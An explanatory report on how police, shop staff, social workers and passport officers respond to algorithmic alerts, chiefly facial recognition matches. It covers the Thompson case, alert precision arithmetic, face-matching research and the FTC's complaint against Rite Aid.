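# How frontline workers respond to algorithmic alerts they are told to act on

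## What an alert asks of the person who receives it

An algorithmic alert is a message from software that a person or a case needs attention. A shop guard gets one when a camera picks up the face of someone the store has banned, and a police officer gets one when a wanted man walks past a camera van. A fraud reviewer is alerted when a benefit claim or card payment looks unusual, and a social worker when a child's records resemble those of children who later came to harm. The message often comes with an instruction, or at least a manager's clear expectation, about what to do next. Frontline workers are the employees who receive these alerts and deal with the people or cases behind them. Many organisations also rely on them to catch the software's mistakes. This arrangement is usually called a human in the loop, which means that a person must review or approve a machine's output before it takes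 effect.

### One alert, from camera to record

One live facial recognition alert in London is well documented because it led to a court case. On 23 February 2024, officers stopped Shaun Thompson, a volunteer who works with young people in areas affected by violence, after he walked past a Metropolitan Police camera near London Bridge station. He later challenged the force's policy on the technology and lost. *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026) describes both his stop and how the system works.

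The process starts with a watchlist of the stored faces of people the police want to find. Software turns each stored face into a set of numbers, does the same with every usable face that passes the camera, and gives each comparison a similarity score. If the score exceeds a preset threshold, an alert appears. The threshold was 0.6 when Thompson walked by and has been 0.64 since late July 2024. The score measures resemblance, so a score of 0.64 does not mean a 64 per cent chance that two faces belong to one person. The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022) explains that a higher threshold flags fewer innocent passers-by but misses more wanted people.

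When a face scores below the threshold, the software immediately deletes its numbers and blurs the face on the operator's screen. This protects privacy, but it also prevents the operator from spotting someone the system should have flagged. The operator can still catch a false alert, where the system has matched someone to the wrong identity.

Thompson was wrongly identified because he looked enough like his brother to score above the threshold against his brother's picture. A court wanted the brother for breach of bail after an allegation that he had seriously injured Thompson. The officers doubted that Thompson was the man on the list, but they still questioned him, made him prove who he was, and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints. They let him go after reading his brother's record on the police computer and seeing a passport photograph on Thompson's phone.

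Staff then record how they handled the alert. The British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026) has reviewers enter their decision in the software and officers report how the encounter went. The Home Office's *Live Facial Recognition Standard Operating Procedures* (2026), which cover immigration checks at ports, require a log of the reviewer's assessment of each alert, the decision and the outcome.

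The public sees less detail. On 18 March 2026, in Wood Green in north London, cameras scanned an estimated 31,360 faces and the software raised 22 alerts, according to the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026). Ten led to arrest, one to another outcome and eleven to no action. Only two of the 22 were false and officers confirmed 19 as true, so at least eight correct alerts led to nothing further. Officers did not necessarily ignore them, because watchlists include people under court orders, whom officers may approach only to check that they are complying with their conditions. The Star's *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) describes one such encounter in Victoria, where officers questioned a man briefly and let him go. The police later explained that the alert concerned court-imposed restrictions, not an arrest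 warrant.

### Matches, flags and scores

Workers can usefully check different things depending on whether an alert is a match, a flag or a score. Facial recognition produces a match, which identifies someone as a particular person, and Thompson's passport photograph settled who he was. A flag marks a case that looks wrong. A fraud reviewer with a flagged claim has to find out whether the odd pattern has an innocent explanation, which may take days and require the claimant's cooperation. A risk score concerns something that has not happened yet, so no document can refute it on the day. If a child with a high score comes to no harm, that does not prove the score wrong either, because a high risk is not a certainty. The worker can only ask whether the data behind the score are current and whether they leave out something the worker knows.

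Every match begins as a similarity score that crosses a threshold, and designers choose how much of that to show. Under the Metropolitan Police rules for searching images after an event, a trained user sees ranked candidates with their scores and judges whether any of them is viable. The list makes it obvious that most of the candidates must be wrong. An alert in the street pairs one passer-by with one stored picture and gives no sign of the lower-scoring candidates.

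Employers also differ in how strongly they press staff to use algorithmic tools. For *From satisficing to artificing* (2021), an interview study of social workers, Thea Snow interviewed two practitioners at a British local authority that had offered its early-intervention staff a two-page computer-generated brief on each case for about a year. Neither was using it, because nobody required them to. In an American county, intake teams looked at a risk score in their weekly meetings and then decided for themselves which reports of abuse to investigate.

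The Metropolitan Police policy of September 2024, which came after Thompson's stop, forbids officers to approach someone automatically because of an alert. But it also sets a "general expectation" that they will approach, subject to their review of the match and an assessment of risk. British Transport Police use nearly the same words. Both forces add that an alert alone does not justify arrest, search or detention, so officers are expected only to talk to the person.

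Under the strictest rules, a case proceeds as the software recommends unless someone with authority approves a change. A worker who disagrees has to fill in a form and perhaps have an awkward conversation, while agreeing takes no extra work. The Home Office procedure instead requires extra steps to act on an alert. A police officer reviews the alert, and an immigration officer must agree with the match before a colleague approaches the passenger and decides what to do.

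### Five responses

Following an alert means carrying out its instructions and nothing more. Some workers do more. The alert near London Bridge gave officers a reason to speak to Thompson, but they added the threat of arrest over fingerprints themselves. An alert may also go unanswered because workers choose not to respond, are not paying attention or are all busy. British Transport Police warn that too large a watchlist may produce more alerts than the force has the resources to manage. Verification is any check the worker makes before acting, from a second look at two photographs to a phone call. An override is a decision to depart from the recommendation of an alert or score and, unlike an unanswered alert, is always deliberate.

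One encounter can involve several of the five responses. Thompson's officers checked, doubted, went beyond what the alert called for and eventually overrode it. None of the five is right or wrong in itself, because the result depends on whether the alert was correct.

| Response | If the alert is correct | If the alert is false |
|---|---|---|
| Following it | The worker reaches the right person or case | The worker acts against the wrong one |
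| Doing more than it instructs | The worker may exceed what the case justifies | The worker adds a second wrong to the first |
| Leaving it unanswered | The worker misses a real case | Nobody suffers, and nobody learns of the error |
| Checking it | The check costs time, and the person may leave | The check can expose the error, if the worker has something to check against |
| Overriding it | The worker throws away a good warning | The worker corrects the machine (a corrective override) |

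The number of alerts in each column depends on their precision, the share that are correct. Precision drops when few of the people in the crowd are being sought. Workers can also make mistakes without a false alert. In February 2026, staff escorted Warren Rajah out of a Sainsbury's supermarket in south London and pointed him to a poster about facial recognition. Retail Gazette's *Facial recognition* reports that Facewatch, the company behind the system, had no alert about him. Sainsbury's apologised for human error.

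### Four tendencies

Researchers have described four habits that make workers more likely to respond to an alert in one way or another. The best known is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described it in the 1990s in work on aviation, and researchers have since studied it in process control and other monitoring jobs. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a study of military cadets, divides it into errors of commission, where someone acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, where someone fails to act because no alert came. It also cites an earlier review which found that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied, so people may become worse at checking software as it improves.

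The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds the bias in newer settings too, including medical diagnosis, though its strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. *Computer Says No* (2021), a paper on decision software in organisations, notes that people examine a decision more thoroughly when they expect to answer for it.

This definition of automation bias is narrower than everyday use of the phrase. An officer who stops a man because he looks just like the picture does not show automation bias if the officer has no evidence that he is someone else. The term also doesn't fit the London Bridge officers well, because they doubted the match and carried on anyway. The expectation to act, or police routine, may explain their conduct better than misplaced trust in the system.

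Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount a machine's output even when it is more accurate than one's own judgment. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey introduced the term in 2015, after experiments in which people gave up on an algorithm more readily than on a human forecaster who had made the same mistake. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as an example. According to them, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment.

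Alarm fatigue is a reduced response to alerts after many false or unimportant ones. The idea comes from research on alarms, much of it in hospitals, where monitors sound all day and few alarms require action. A nurse may stop paying much attention to the alarms without distrusting the monitor. Selective adherence, a term from public administration, means following a machine's advice mainly when it agrees with what one already believes. Experimenters in that field found that people more readily accepted a prediction of poor performance when it concerned a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority. They found no significant difference between an algorithm's prediction and a human expert's.

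*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), a study of child-protection screening, treats automation bias and algorithm aversion as opposites, one producing too much compliance and the other too little. The type of task and the level of automation indicate which is likely to dominate. Kahn and colleagues distinguish the two more sharply, since a person without automation bias is not necessarily averse to algorithms and may just be using the tool as intended. Their view seems more useful for frontline work, where the same employee can have good reasons to accept one alert and reject the next.

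### Discretion, and what social workers do with it

The workers who receive alerts already have a lot of discretion in their jobs. The American political scientist Michael Lipsky used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for police officers, teachers, welfare workers and other public employees who deal directly with citizens and have real latitude in how they treat them. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), he argued that they never have enough time or information for their cases, so they simplify and rely on routines, and that these routines together become the policy citizens actually experience. A police force can set a general written expectation that officers engage after an alert, but each officer decides whether that means two polite questions or a demand for fingerprints. Shop guards and bank staff are private employees, so they fall outside Lipsky's definition, but their position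 is much the same.

Snow applied this idea to children's services. The designers of the tools used there recommend that staff combine the output with their own judgment, and European data protection law limits decisions made by software alone. Many people still fear that workers will do whatever the computer says. To find out what practitioners did, Snow interviewed 13 of them at four sites in Britain and the United States, for about an hour each, and had them talk through three realistic cases.

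Nine of the 13 interviewees described combining the tool with their own judgment, which Snow calls "artificing", while five set the tool aside and one deferred to it (two people fell into two groups). Thirteen interviews are too few to establish how common each pattern is. Five of the interviewees were not using the tool they discussed, so their answers were hypothetical, and people may like to present themselves as independent-minded. But all three patterns appeared among four users of the same dashboard in one local authority, so it is hard to believe that the software alone determines the response.

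Workers combined the tools' output with their own judgment in different ways. An American screener who had decided against responding to a report would review it again if the score was high, without necessarily changing the decision. A British practitioner who knew that the dashboard's data were out of date used its flags to pick priority children, then gave partner organisations two weeks to gather current information before they all met. Their judgment was not always good. Seven of the nine also showed signs of bias in the test cases. In one case, the tool rated a boy low-risk a week after staff had wrongly closed a near-identical case, and several practitioners said the earlier mistake would make them more cautious about him. Snow reads this as bias but grants that it could be sensible learning from experience.

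The practitioners who disregarded the tool tended to know little about it. One had "no clue" how it calculated a score. Another assumed that it could not use the kind of observations found in case notes, though it did. But some of the distrust was justified. One practitioner had gone to a school to discuss a child flagged as high-risk and learned there that the child had died. Snow classifies all five as algorithm-averse because the tool had no effect on their decisions. The study did not measure whether the tool was more accurate than they were, so some of them may have been right to disregard it, in which case they would not be averse under the strict definition.

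The single case of deference is doubtful too. The practitioner said that flags would not guide her decision. But when Snow gave her a case in which the tool rated a child high-risk although her own contact with the child had raised no concerns, she said she would investigate immediately, because five flags were "very significant". Snow suspects she was being cautious more than obedient. A colleague at the American site, one of the five who set the tool aside, was similarly cautious and would never drop a case because of a low score. Both would have ended up looking into the family, one by following a high rating and the other by dismissing a low one. Snow found nobody who would close a case against their own judgment because the tool rated it low.

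## How a human check changes the error rate

Very few of the people who walk past a facial recognition camera are on the watchlist, so software that rarely makes a mistake about any one passer-by can still raise as many false alerts as true ones. The worker has to sort them. How much this helps depends on the mix of true and false alerts, whose effect can be calculated, and on how well people can tell similar-looking strangers apart. Psychologists have been measuring that ability since the 1990s and have found that the task is harder than it looks.

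### From the false alert rate to precision

Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, depends on three numbers. The base rate, *b*, is the share of the crowd that is on the watchlist. The hit rate, *h*, is the share of those people for whom the software raises a correct alert. The false alert rate, *f*, is the share of everyone else for whom it raises an alert by mistake. True alerts then amount to *b* × *h* of the crowd and false alerts to (1 − *b*) × *f*, so

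precision = (*b* × *h*) / (*b* × *h* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Suppose the software scans a crowd of 100,000 that includes 10 people on the watchlist. If it detects 90 per cent of them and raises one false alert for every 10,000 other people, it produces 9 true alerts and about 10 false ones, so its precision is 9 out of 19, or about 47 per cent. A guard who acted on every alert would approach the wrong person slightly more often than the right one, even though the software wrongly flagged only about 10 of the 99,990 people who were not on the list.

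Police forces in England and Wales use the more flattering of these two figures. The College of Policing defines the false alert rate as a share of all the people who pass the camera, rather than a share of alerts. Its example is a system that recognises 90 per cent of listed people and has a false alert rate of 0.1 per cent. In the crowd above, that system would raise 9 true alerts and 100 false ones, a precision of 8 per cent. The College's measure is right for a passer-by who wants to know the chance of a wrongful stop, but an officer looking at an alert needs the precision.

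Even with the same software, precision also depends on how many listed people are in the crowd. If 100 of the 100,000 people are listed instead of 10, precision rises from 47 to 90 per cent. This helps explain why the Metropolitan Police had much better results at Wood Green, where the false alert rate was close to the one in this example but many more listed people walked by.

The hit rate is the hardest of the three to measure, because nobody knows how many wanted people passed unnoticed. The College describes a test in which a force puts its own staff on a separate watchlist, sends them through the crowd and counts how many the system picks up. Without such a test, an organisation can only guess how many people the system missed, even though it can count the false alerts.

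### One checker, then two

If a worker reviews each alert and rejects 70 per cent of the false ones while accepting 90 per cent of the true ones, 8.1 of the 9 true alerts and 3 of the 10 false alerts remain, so precision rises to about 73 per cent. The check prevents seven wrongful approaches but misses almost one wanted person.

Odds give the same answer more quickly. Before the check, the odds that an alert is correct are 9 to 10, or 0.9. The worker accepts true alerts three times as often as false ones (90 per cent against 30), so the check multiplies the odds by three, to 2.7. An accepted alert therefore has a 73 per cent chance of being correct. If a worker accepts every alert, the check multiplies the odds by one and so has no effect, even if the employer's written procedure is thorough.

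The effect of this multiplier depends on the starting odds. With the College's illustrative figures, the same worker raises precision from 8 to only 21 per cent, so nearly four in five of the alerts that pass a fairly good check are still wrong. If 90 of every 100 alerts are correct, the worker rejects 9 true ones and 7 false ones, and so makes more mistakes than he corrects. For a worker with these rates, the two balance when 87.5 per cent of alerts are correct. This calculation treats a missed match and a wrongful approach as equally bad, but in most settings they are not. An employer who cares mainly about not accusing innocent people might keep the check even when precision is well above that point.

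A New Zealand supermarket trial required two trained staff to agree on each match. If the second person has the same error rates as the first and makes errors independently, 7.3 true alerts and 0.9 false ones remain, and precision reaches 89 per cent. However, the second check also loses more true matches. Of the ten listed people in the crowd, the software misses one and the two checkers together reject another 1.7.

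Independence is a strong assumption. It means the second checker still has only a 30 per cent chance of accepting a false alert that the first has accepted. If both checkers make exactly the same errors, the second accepts whatever the first accepted and precision stays at 73 per cent.

Two checkers who never confer can still make the same errors, because some pairs of faces are hard for everyone. Suppose half of the false alerts are crude mistakes, which any worker rejects 95 per cent of the time, and half are close lookalikes, which any worker rejects only 45 per cent of the time. Each worker still rejects 70 per cent of false alerts on average. But nearly all of the false alerts that get past the first checker are lookalikes, so the second checker rejects only about half of them, and precision reaches 83 per cent instead of the 89 per cent it would reach if the checkers' errors were independent.

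| Arrangement | True alerts left | False alerts left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| One checker | 8.1 | 3 | 73% |
| Two checkers who must agree, independent errors | 7.3 | 0.9 | 89% |
| Two who must agree, lookalikes hard for both | 7.3 | 1.5 | 83% |
| Two who must agree, identical errors | 8.1 | 3 | 73% |
| Two checkers, either may accept | 8.9 | 5.1 | 64% |

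The evidence suggests that people find the same faces hard. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024), Mueller, Hancock and colleagues had separate groups of Londoners judge the same 160 pairs of photographs. The groups' average ratings of each pair correlated at about 0.9, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Two individual colleagues would agree less, because averaging reduces the effect of individual differences. Even so, their errors are unlikely to be fully independent, so a second checker probably adds less than the 89 per cent in the table.

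### Moving the threshold

An organisation can also reduce false alerts by raising the threshold, but it will miss more matches. The three settings below use invented but plausible rates for the same crowd, with the same single worker checking the alerts.

| Threshold | Hit rate | False alerts per 100,000 others | Software alone: true, false, precision | After one checker: true, false, precision |
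|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 95% | 100 | 9.5, 100, 9% | 8.6, 30, 22% |
| Middle | 90% | 10 | 9, 10, 47% | 8.1, 3, 73% |
| Higher | 80% | 1 | 8, 1, 89% | 7.2, 0.3, 96% |

With these numbers, the higher threshold alone does about as well as the middle threshold with two independent checkers, and it takes no staff time. However, it misses more people, and no checker can recover them. The trade-off between errors may be less favourable in real systems, but the two options are worth comparing before anyone hires a second reviewer.

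The last column probably overstates the benefit of the higher threshold, because it is based on the worker still rejecting 70 per cent of false alerts. The few false alerts that pass a strict threshold are the ones that most resemble real cases, so the worker would probably reject a smaller share of them.

The false alert rate also depends on the size of the watchlist. *Accuracy and fairness of facial recognition technology in real-world, low-quality police images*, an experiment with degraded pictures, expresses the false identification rate as a function of the number of stored faces and the threshold. Each added face is another person a passer-by might resemble, so a false alert rate measured with a short list may not hold for a long one.

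### How well people compare unfamiliar faces

When people are asked whether two photographs of unfamiliar faces show the same person, the average person gets 10 to 30 per cent of the pairs wrong in standard tests, according to *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024). Guessing would get 50 per cent wrong. The task may seem as if it should be simple because people easily recognise family, friends and celebrities, even in bad photographs.

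People still make mistakes matching faces to photographs when the person is in front of them. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), Australian passport officers compared photographs with the people presenting them. They accepted 14 per cent of the "fraudulent" photographs and did no better than students.

The closest laboratory equivalent to checking an alert is a task that passport offices use to detect fraud. Software compares an applicant's new photograph with existing passport photographs and lists the most similar faces. If one of them shows the applicant under another name, the application may be fraudulent. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, recreated this task with real passport photographs and the kind of software the Australian passport office was using. For each applicant,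 the software searched more than a million faces and returned the eight most similar. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-ranked face with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or decide that none of the eight matched.

The 24 passport staff who reviewed such lists as part of their job were right 48.1 per cent of the time, and a comparison group of 48 untrained people scored 47.6 per cent. Half of the lists did not contain the applicant, so someone who answered "none of them" every time would have scored 50 per cent but never caught a fraud. The staff had between two months and 26 years of service, and their accuracy did not rise with time in the job.

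The task was hard partly because the older photographs were on average six to ten years old. But ageing can't explain why people so often picked someone from lists that did not contain the applicant. White and colleagues attribute this to how the software selects faces. A person assembling a line-up by hand has a limited set of faces to choose from, while the software finds the eight people among a million who most resemble the applicant. The comparison left to the human becomes harder as the software gets better at finding resemblance and can search more faces.

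Accuracy was slightly higher for non-white applicants (52.3 per cent) than for white applicants (48.1 per cent), although people usually do worse with faces of another ethnic group. This result fits the explanation above, because about three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white, so the software had many more white faces to choose from and may have found closer lookalikes for white applicants. The researchers had not planned this comparison and offer this only as a possible explanation.

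The same selection applies to live alerts. Of all the innocent people who pass the camera, the system flags only the few who resemble someone on the list, as Shaun Thompson resembled his brother. A test that pairs strangers at random would therefore overstate how many false alerts a worker can catch.

Another problem with candidate lists is that some face always comes top. The Italian police system returns 50 candidates for every search, whether or not the wanted person is in the database (Naser, Tessitore and colleagues, 2026, *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*). People are reluctant to reject a whole list. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) showed 149 Americans a surveillance image of a robber beside three presumably innocent men and told them that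 software had picked the men as possible matches. Seventy-four per cent identified one of the three as the robber, although similarity ratings suggested that the men did not look very much like him. The participants were online volunteers, and most did badly on an attention check, so the exact percentage deserves less weight than the general tendency to pick someone.

### When the software has already given its verdict

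A worker who receives a face recognition alert does not compare the faces with an open mind, because the system has already classified them as a match. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, measured how such a result affects human judgment. They gave 376 volunteers in Maryland a paper booklet of 12 difficult face pairs, plus two celebrity pairs to check attention. The volunteers rated on a seven-point scale how sure they were that each pair showed one person. One group saw only the faces. For the other groups, the researchers labelled each pair "same person" or "different people" without regard to the truth, and attributed the labels to a computer or to a human reviewer.

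| Label on the pair | Pairs of different people wrongly accepted as one person | Pairs of one person correctly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

The labels did not measurably reduce the volunteers' ability to tell matching pairs from non-matching ones. In an earlier experiment, *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann found that wrong labels lowered accuracy and suggested that labels might draw attention away from the faces. Howard and colleagues found something closer to a change in how much resemblance each person requires to call two faces a match. The word "same" lowers that threshold, so people accept more true matches and more false ones.

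With the "same person" label, the volunteers rejected 75 per cent of false matches, a little better than the 70 per cent assumed for the imaginary worker above, but accepted only 72 per cent of true ones instead of the assumed 90. In the crowd of 100,000, they would leave 6.5 true alerts and 2.5 false ones. Precision would be 72 per cent, almost the same as before, but the check would now reject 2.5 of the 9 true matches. The volunteers had only photographs, whereas a police officer can ask for a name or a bank card, so this estimate covers the first look at the screen, not the whole encounter.

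A label swayed volunteers just as much when it came from a person as when it came from a computer, even though more of them distrusted other people's ability to identify a face (18 per cent) than a computer's (8 per cent). In a two-person check, a second reviewer who knows that a colleague has accepted the match therefore starts with a lower threshold for accepting it, so the two decisions are not independent. Stewart and Kukucka recommend that the second reviewer work without knowing the first one's decision.

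The labels in that experiment carried no information, so following them could not have helped, but real systems are usually right. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, ran five experiments with about 600 people in Britain. Everyone first judged 84 pairs of faces alone. They then judged another 84, and some of them also saw a simulated system's verdict on each pair. The researchers based these verdicts on a real algorithm that had judged every pair correctly, so they introduced errors by reversing its answer on a few of the pairs closest to its threshold.

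People working alone were right on about three-quarters of pairs. With help from a system that was right on 97.6 per cent, they reached 83.5 per cent in one experiment and 86.6 per cent in another, where they also saw the system's similarity scores. They would have done much better by copying the system, and the researchers had told them truthfully how accurate it was. Instead, they overruled many of its correct verdicts and accepted many of the wrong ones.

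In one experiment, Carragher and Hancock had the system make errors only on pairs of faces that about nine in ten people or more got right alone. People using the system scored 82.9 per cent, while the system alone scored 90.5. The researchers had expected the combination to beat the system, because people would correct its obvious mistakes and follow it on the rest. But people did worse on the easy pairs when a wrong verdict appeared beside them. Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues later reanalysed the data in *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* and found that the results fitted some of the least efficient statistical models of how two decision-makers might combine their judgments.

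A human check and an algorithm are most useful together when they make mistakes on different faces. In the same data, when two photographs showed one person, the pairs that people found hard also tended to be the ones the algorithm scored as less alike (a correlation of 0.56). The link was much weaker (0.27) for photographs of two different people, the kind of pair that produces a false alert. So people may easily spot some of a system's false alerts. Mueller and colleagues, for example, mention algorithms that match people who are apparently of different sexes. But workers have to trust their own eyes to catch these errors, and in these experiments they often did not.

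People rely more on the software when they are short of time. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 Americans saw pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and judged whether they showed the same person. They could then revise their answer after seeing that of a system that was right on 92.3 per cent of pairs. Accuracy rose from 65.3 to 78.9 per cent, with the largest gain on pairs shown for two seconds, but it fell on the pairs the system got wrong.

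People were more likely to switch to the system's answer when they were unsure of their own. When they had only guessed, they switched on 30 per cent of the pairs the system judged correctly and 33 per cent of those it judged wrongly. When they had been definite, they switched on 6.7 per cent in both cases. These shares are a rough measure because they include pairs on which the person and the system already agreed, but they suggest that people decide whether to follow the system by how unsure they feel, with little sense of whether it is right in a given case.

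### Examiners and super-recognisers

Some people are much better at this than others. White and colleagues also tested seven facial examiners, specialists who investigate suspected passport fraud and sometimes testify in court. The examiners scored 69.1 per cent on the candidate lists, about 20 points above the ordinary reviewers. They missed the applicant's face as often as everyone else but picked a wrong face less often. People who review alerts need this skill most, because it removes false alerts without losing more true ones.

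Seven examiners is a small group, and the experiment can't show whether their accuracy came from training or talent. They had colleagues to consult and may have received feedback on their decisions, or they may have got the job because they were already good at it. Talent clearly matters, because accuracy among individual passport staff ranged from 20 to 85 per cent.

"Super-recognisers", people with an exceptional ability to remember or compare faces, are at the top end of the range. Mueller and colleagues count them, along with professional examiners, among the groups that reliably do well on matching tests. But *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement* notes that researchers still disagree about how to identify them, and that nobody has established how much better than average they are. Their scores also vary with the task, so someone who is exceptionally good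 at remembering faces may not be the best at comparing two photographs of strangers.

People also differ in how well they use the software's advice. Carragher and colleagues tested 160 people with a system that was right on 95 per cent of pairs. The average person again did worse than the system alone, but a few reached 100 per cent by following it whenever it was right and overruling it whenever it was wrong. People who trusted automation more than their own ability gained more from the system. Such trust makes sense only when the system is more accurate than the person, as it was here.

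Most alerts do not go to specialists. Stewart and Kukucka cite an official American review that found only 5 per cent of the FBI agents who used facial recognition had completed training in it. A shop guard working from a screen probably performs more like the ordinary passport reviewers than like the examiners.

### Rare targets and frequent false alarms

In nearly all of these experiments, people see equal numbers of matches and non-matches. In real work one is rarer than the other, and people miss more of whatever is rare. Mueller and colleagues describe an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which participants checked for people using someone else's identity. Participants missed about 25 per cent of these mismatches when they made up half of the pairs, and nearly 50 per cent when they made up only a tenth.

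After a long run of matches, people expect another match and need stronger evidence to answer anything else, even when the faces are no harder to compare. This adjustment is sensible if they care only about the total number of correct answers, since the common answer is usually right, but it defeats the purpose of a check meant to find the exception. White and colleagues cite one estimate that about 1 in 400 British passport applications is fraudulent, so the 48 per cent that passport staff scored on evenly balanced lists may overstate how well they do at work.

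Workers tend to misjudge whichever kind of alert they see less often, and the system's precision determines which kind that is. In the College of Policing's illustration, 92 per cent of alerts are false, so a worker will tend to dismiss the true matches. In a system where 90 per cent of alerts are correct, the worker will tend to let the false ones through. More precise software therefore produces fewer false alerts but may make each one harder to catch. The 70 per cent rejection rate in the worked example can therefore change with the system's precision, even if the worker stays the same.

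Mueller and colleagues tested this with real machine verdicts. They showed 110 Londoners 160 pairs, of which only 16 were of different people, along with the output of a system that got every pair right. Half of the participants saw only the system's verdict, "match" or "mismatch", and half saw its similarity score. Both groups improved by about the same amount, though nobody reached 100 per cent accuracy. But those who saw only the verdict drifted towards answering "match" within the first quarter of the test. They did so even on their first look at a pair, before the verdict appeared. The scores seem to have slowed the drift, because a "match" that barely passed the threshold looked different from a clear one. The researchers suspect that border staff, who know the harm a missed impostor can do, would be less prone to the habit than paid volunteers, but they did not test any border staff.

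Frequent false alarms can also lead to alarm fatigue, which, unlike a check, does not improve precision. If a tired guard answers only half of the alerts, regardless of which are true, he responds to 4.5 true alerts and 5 false ones. Precision is still 47 per cent, but the system finds half as many wanted people. The alerts he answers are wrong as often as before, so his experience gives him no reason to trust them more.

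People seem to notice when a system is unreliable. In two of Carragher and Hancock's experiments, one group worked with a system that was right on only 54.8 per cent of pairs of faces. Its verdicts neither helped nor harmed them, even in the experiment where the researchers had said only that it would be right on "most" pairs. Those participants could discount the system and still judge the faces themselves, whereas a guard who discounts an alert may never look at the face.

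## Shop staff and facial recognition alerts

Shop workers can ignore an alert on their phone, unlike laboratory volunteers, who have to give an answer about every pair of faces. The most detailed evidence of what shop workers do comes from Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain that used facial recognition in hundreds of its shops from at least 2012 until 2020. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection regulator, sued the company over it. In its complaint, the FTC (2023) relied heavily on outcomes that Rite Aid's staff had recorded. Rite Aid settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The FTC's proposed settlement would require the company to delete the images it had collected and stop using facial recognition for security for five years.

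### Two photographs and an instruction

Rite Aid put people on its watchlist if it believed they had committed or attempted a crime in one of its shops, or if the police had asked businesses to look out for them. The list held at least tens of thousands of people. The company trained security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible" and generally kept the pictures of people on the list indefinitely. Many of the pictures were of poor quality because staff took them from security cameras, often at night, or with their phones.

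When the match between a customer's face and a stored picture scored above the threshold, Rite Aid staff got an alert on a work phone with both photographs and an instruction. For most entries the instruction was "Approach and Identify", which meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused. For other entries, staff were to watch the person while providing customer service, escort a patient to the pharmacy counter, or call the emergency number. Rite Aid's process formally included human review, because staff were supposed to act only if they believed the match was right.

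Staff had little information for judging the alerts, which generally left out the similarity score even though low-scoring alerts were wrong more often. Low-scoring alerts were more common in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group, and for stored pictures of people with typically female names. About 80 per cent of all Rite Aid shops were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60 per cent of the shops with facial recognition were in areas where they were not.

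The "identify" part of the instruction meant calling out the name on the watchlist before asking the person to leave. But by July 2020 most entries had no name. Staff still recorded thousands of cases in which they asked someone to leave because of a match to a nameless entry. The company did not require them to check identification first.

Rite Aid's policy called for one to two hours of training, but the company rarely had any record that a worker had received it. The training covered how to use the app and add new faces. It barely mentioned that alerts could be wrong and never explained how to compare two faces. Years of practice had not made Australian passport staff any better at comparing faces, so an hour's lesson might not have helped much with that. Rite Aid could at least have told workers how often to expect a false alert, but it did not know, because it had not tested either supplier's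 system before using it or tracked the error rate afterwards.

The second supplier's alerts did include a warning, describing each match as "PROBABLE" and advising discretion. This did not always prevent mistakes, even ones that should have been obvious. In one shop, the software matched a Black woman to a picture that employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair". They called the police and asked the woman to leave before they realised the mistake. People in the experiments made much the same error when they missed easy mismatches because a wrong verdict appeared beside them.

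### What Rite Aid's staff did next

Rite Aid's later software let staff "resolve" an alert by recording the outcome, such as a bad match or a request that the customer leave. The company required staff to do this for every alert, but between December 2019 and July 2020 they left about two thirds unresolved.

The share of alerts that staff ignored could be anything up to two thirds, because they may have responded to some without recording it. A worker may have glanced at the phone, seen that the match was wrong and gone back to work, or walked a customer to the door without filling in the record.

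One picture that staff in the Bronx, New York, added to the system in mid-May 2020 had produced over 1,000 alerts by July. The FTC says this was nearly 5 per cent of all alerts in the period, so the whole system must have raised over 20,000 in roughly ten weeks. The FTC also says that 130-odd shops made up a majority of those using the technology, so there can't have been many more than 260. This works out at about one alert per shop per day, which is low by the standards of a hospital ward, but each alert potentially meant confronting a stranger.

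Many staff checked the alerts, since they marked thousands as false. Others went further than instructed. When told only to observe the person or provide customer service, staff more often recorded asking the customer to leave than observing them. Part of this gap may come from what people bother to write down, since an uneventful visit leaves little to report. Still, the FTC describes harsher action than instructed as frequent, though it does not explain why. Habit may be one reason, because most watchlist entries carried the instruction to approach the person and ask them to leave, and staff may have come to respond to other alerts the same way.

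Staff followed customers around shops, searched them, accused them of theft in front of family or co-workers, and kept some from buying medicine. Acting on a false alert, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl, who was so upset that her mother missed work.

Much of the damage came from a few bad entries. In one five-day period, a single stored picture set off over 900 alerts in more than 130 shops across the country, and in several cases staff asked the customer to leave. A guard in Philadelphia who got one of these alerts saw only two photographs that looked somewhat alike, not that the same picture had just set off alerts in Los Angeles and Detroit. Head office could have seen the pattern, but it did not act on what staff reported.

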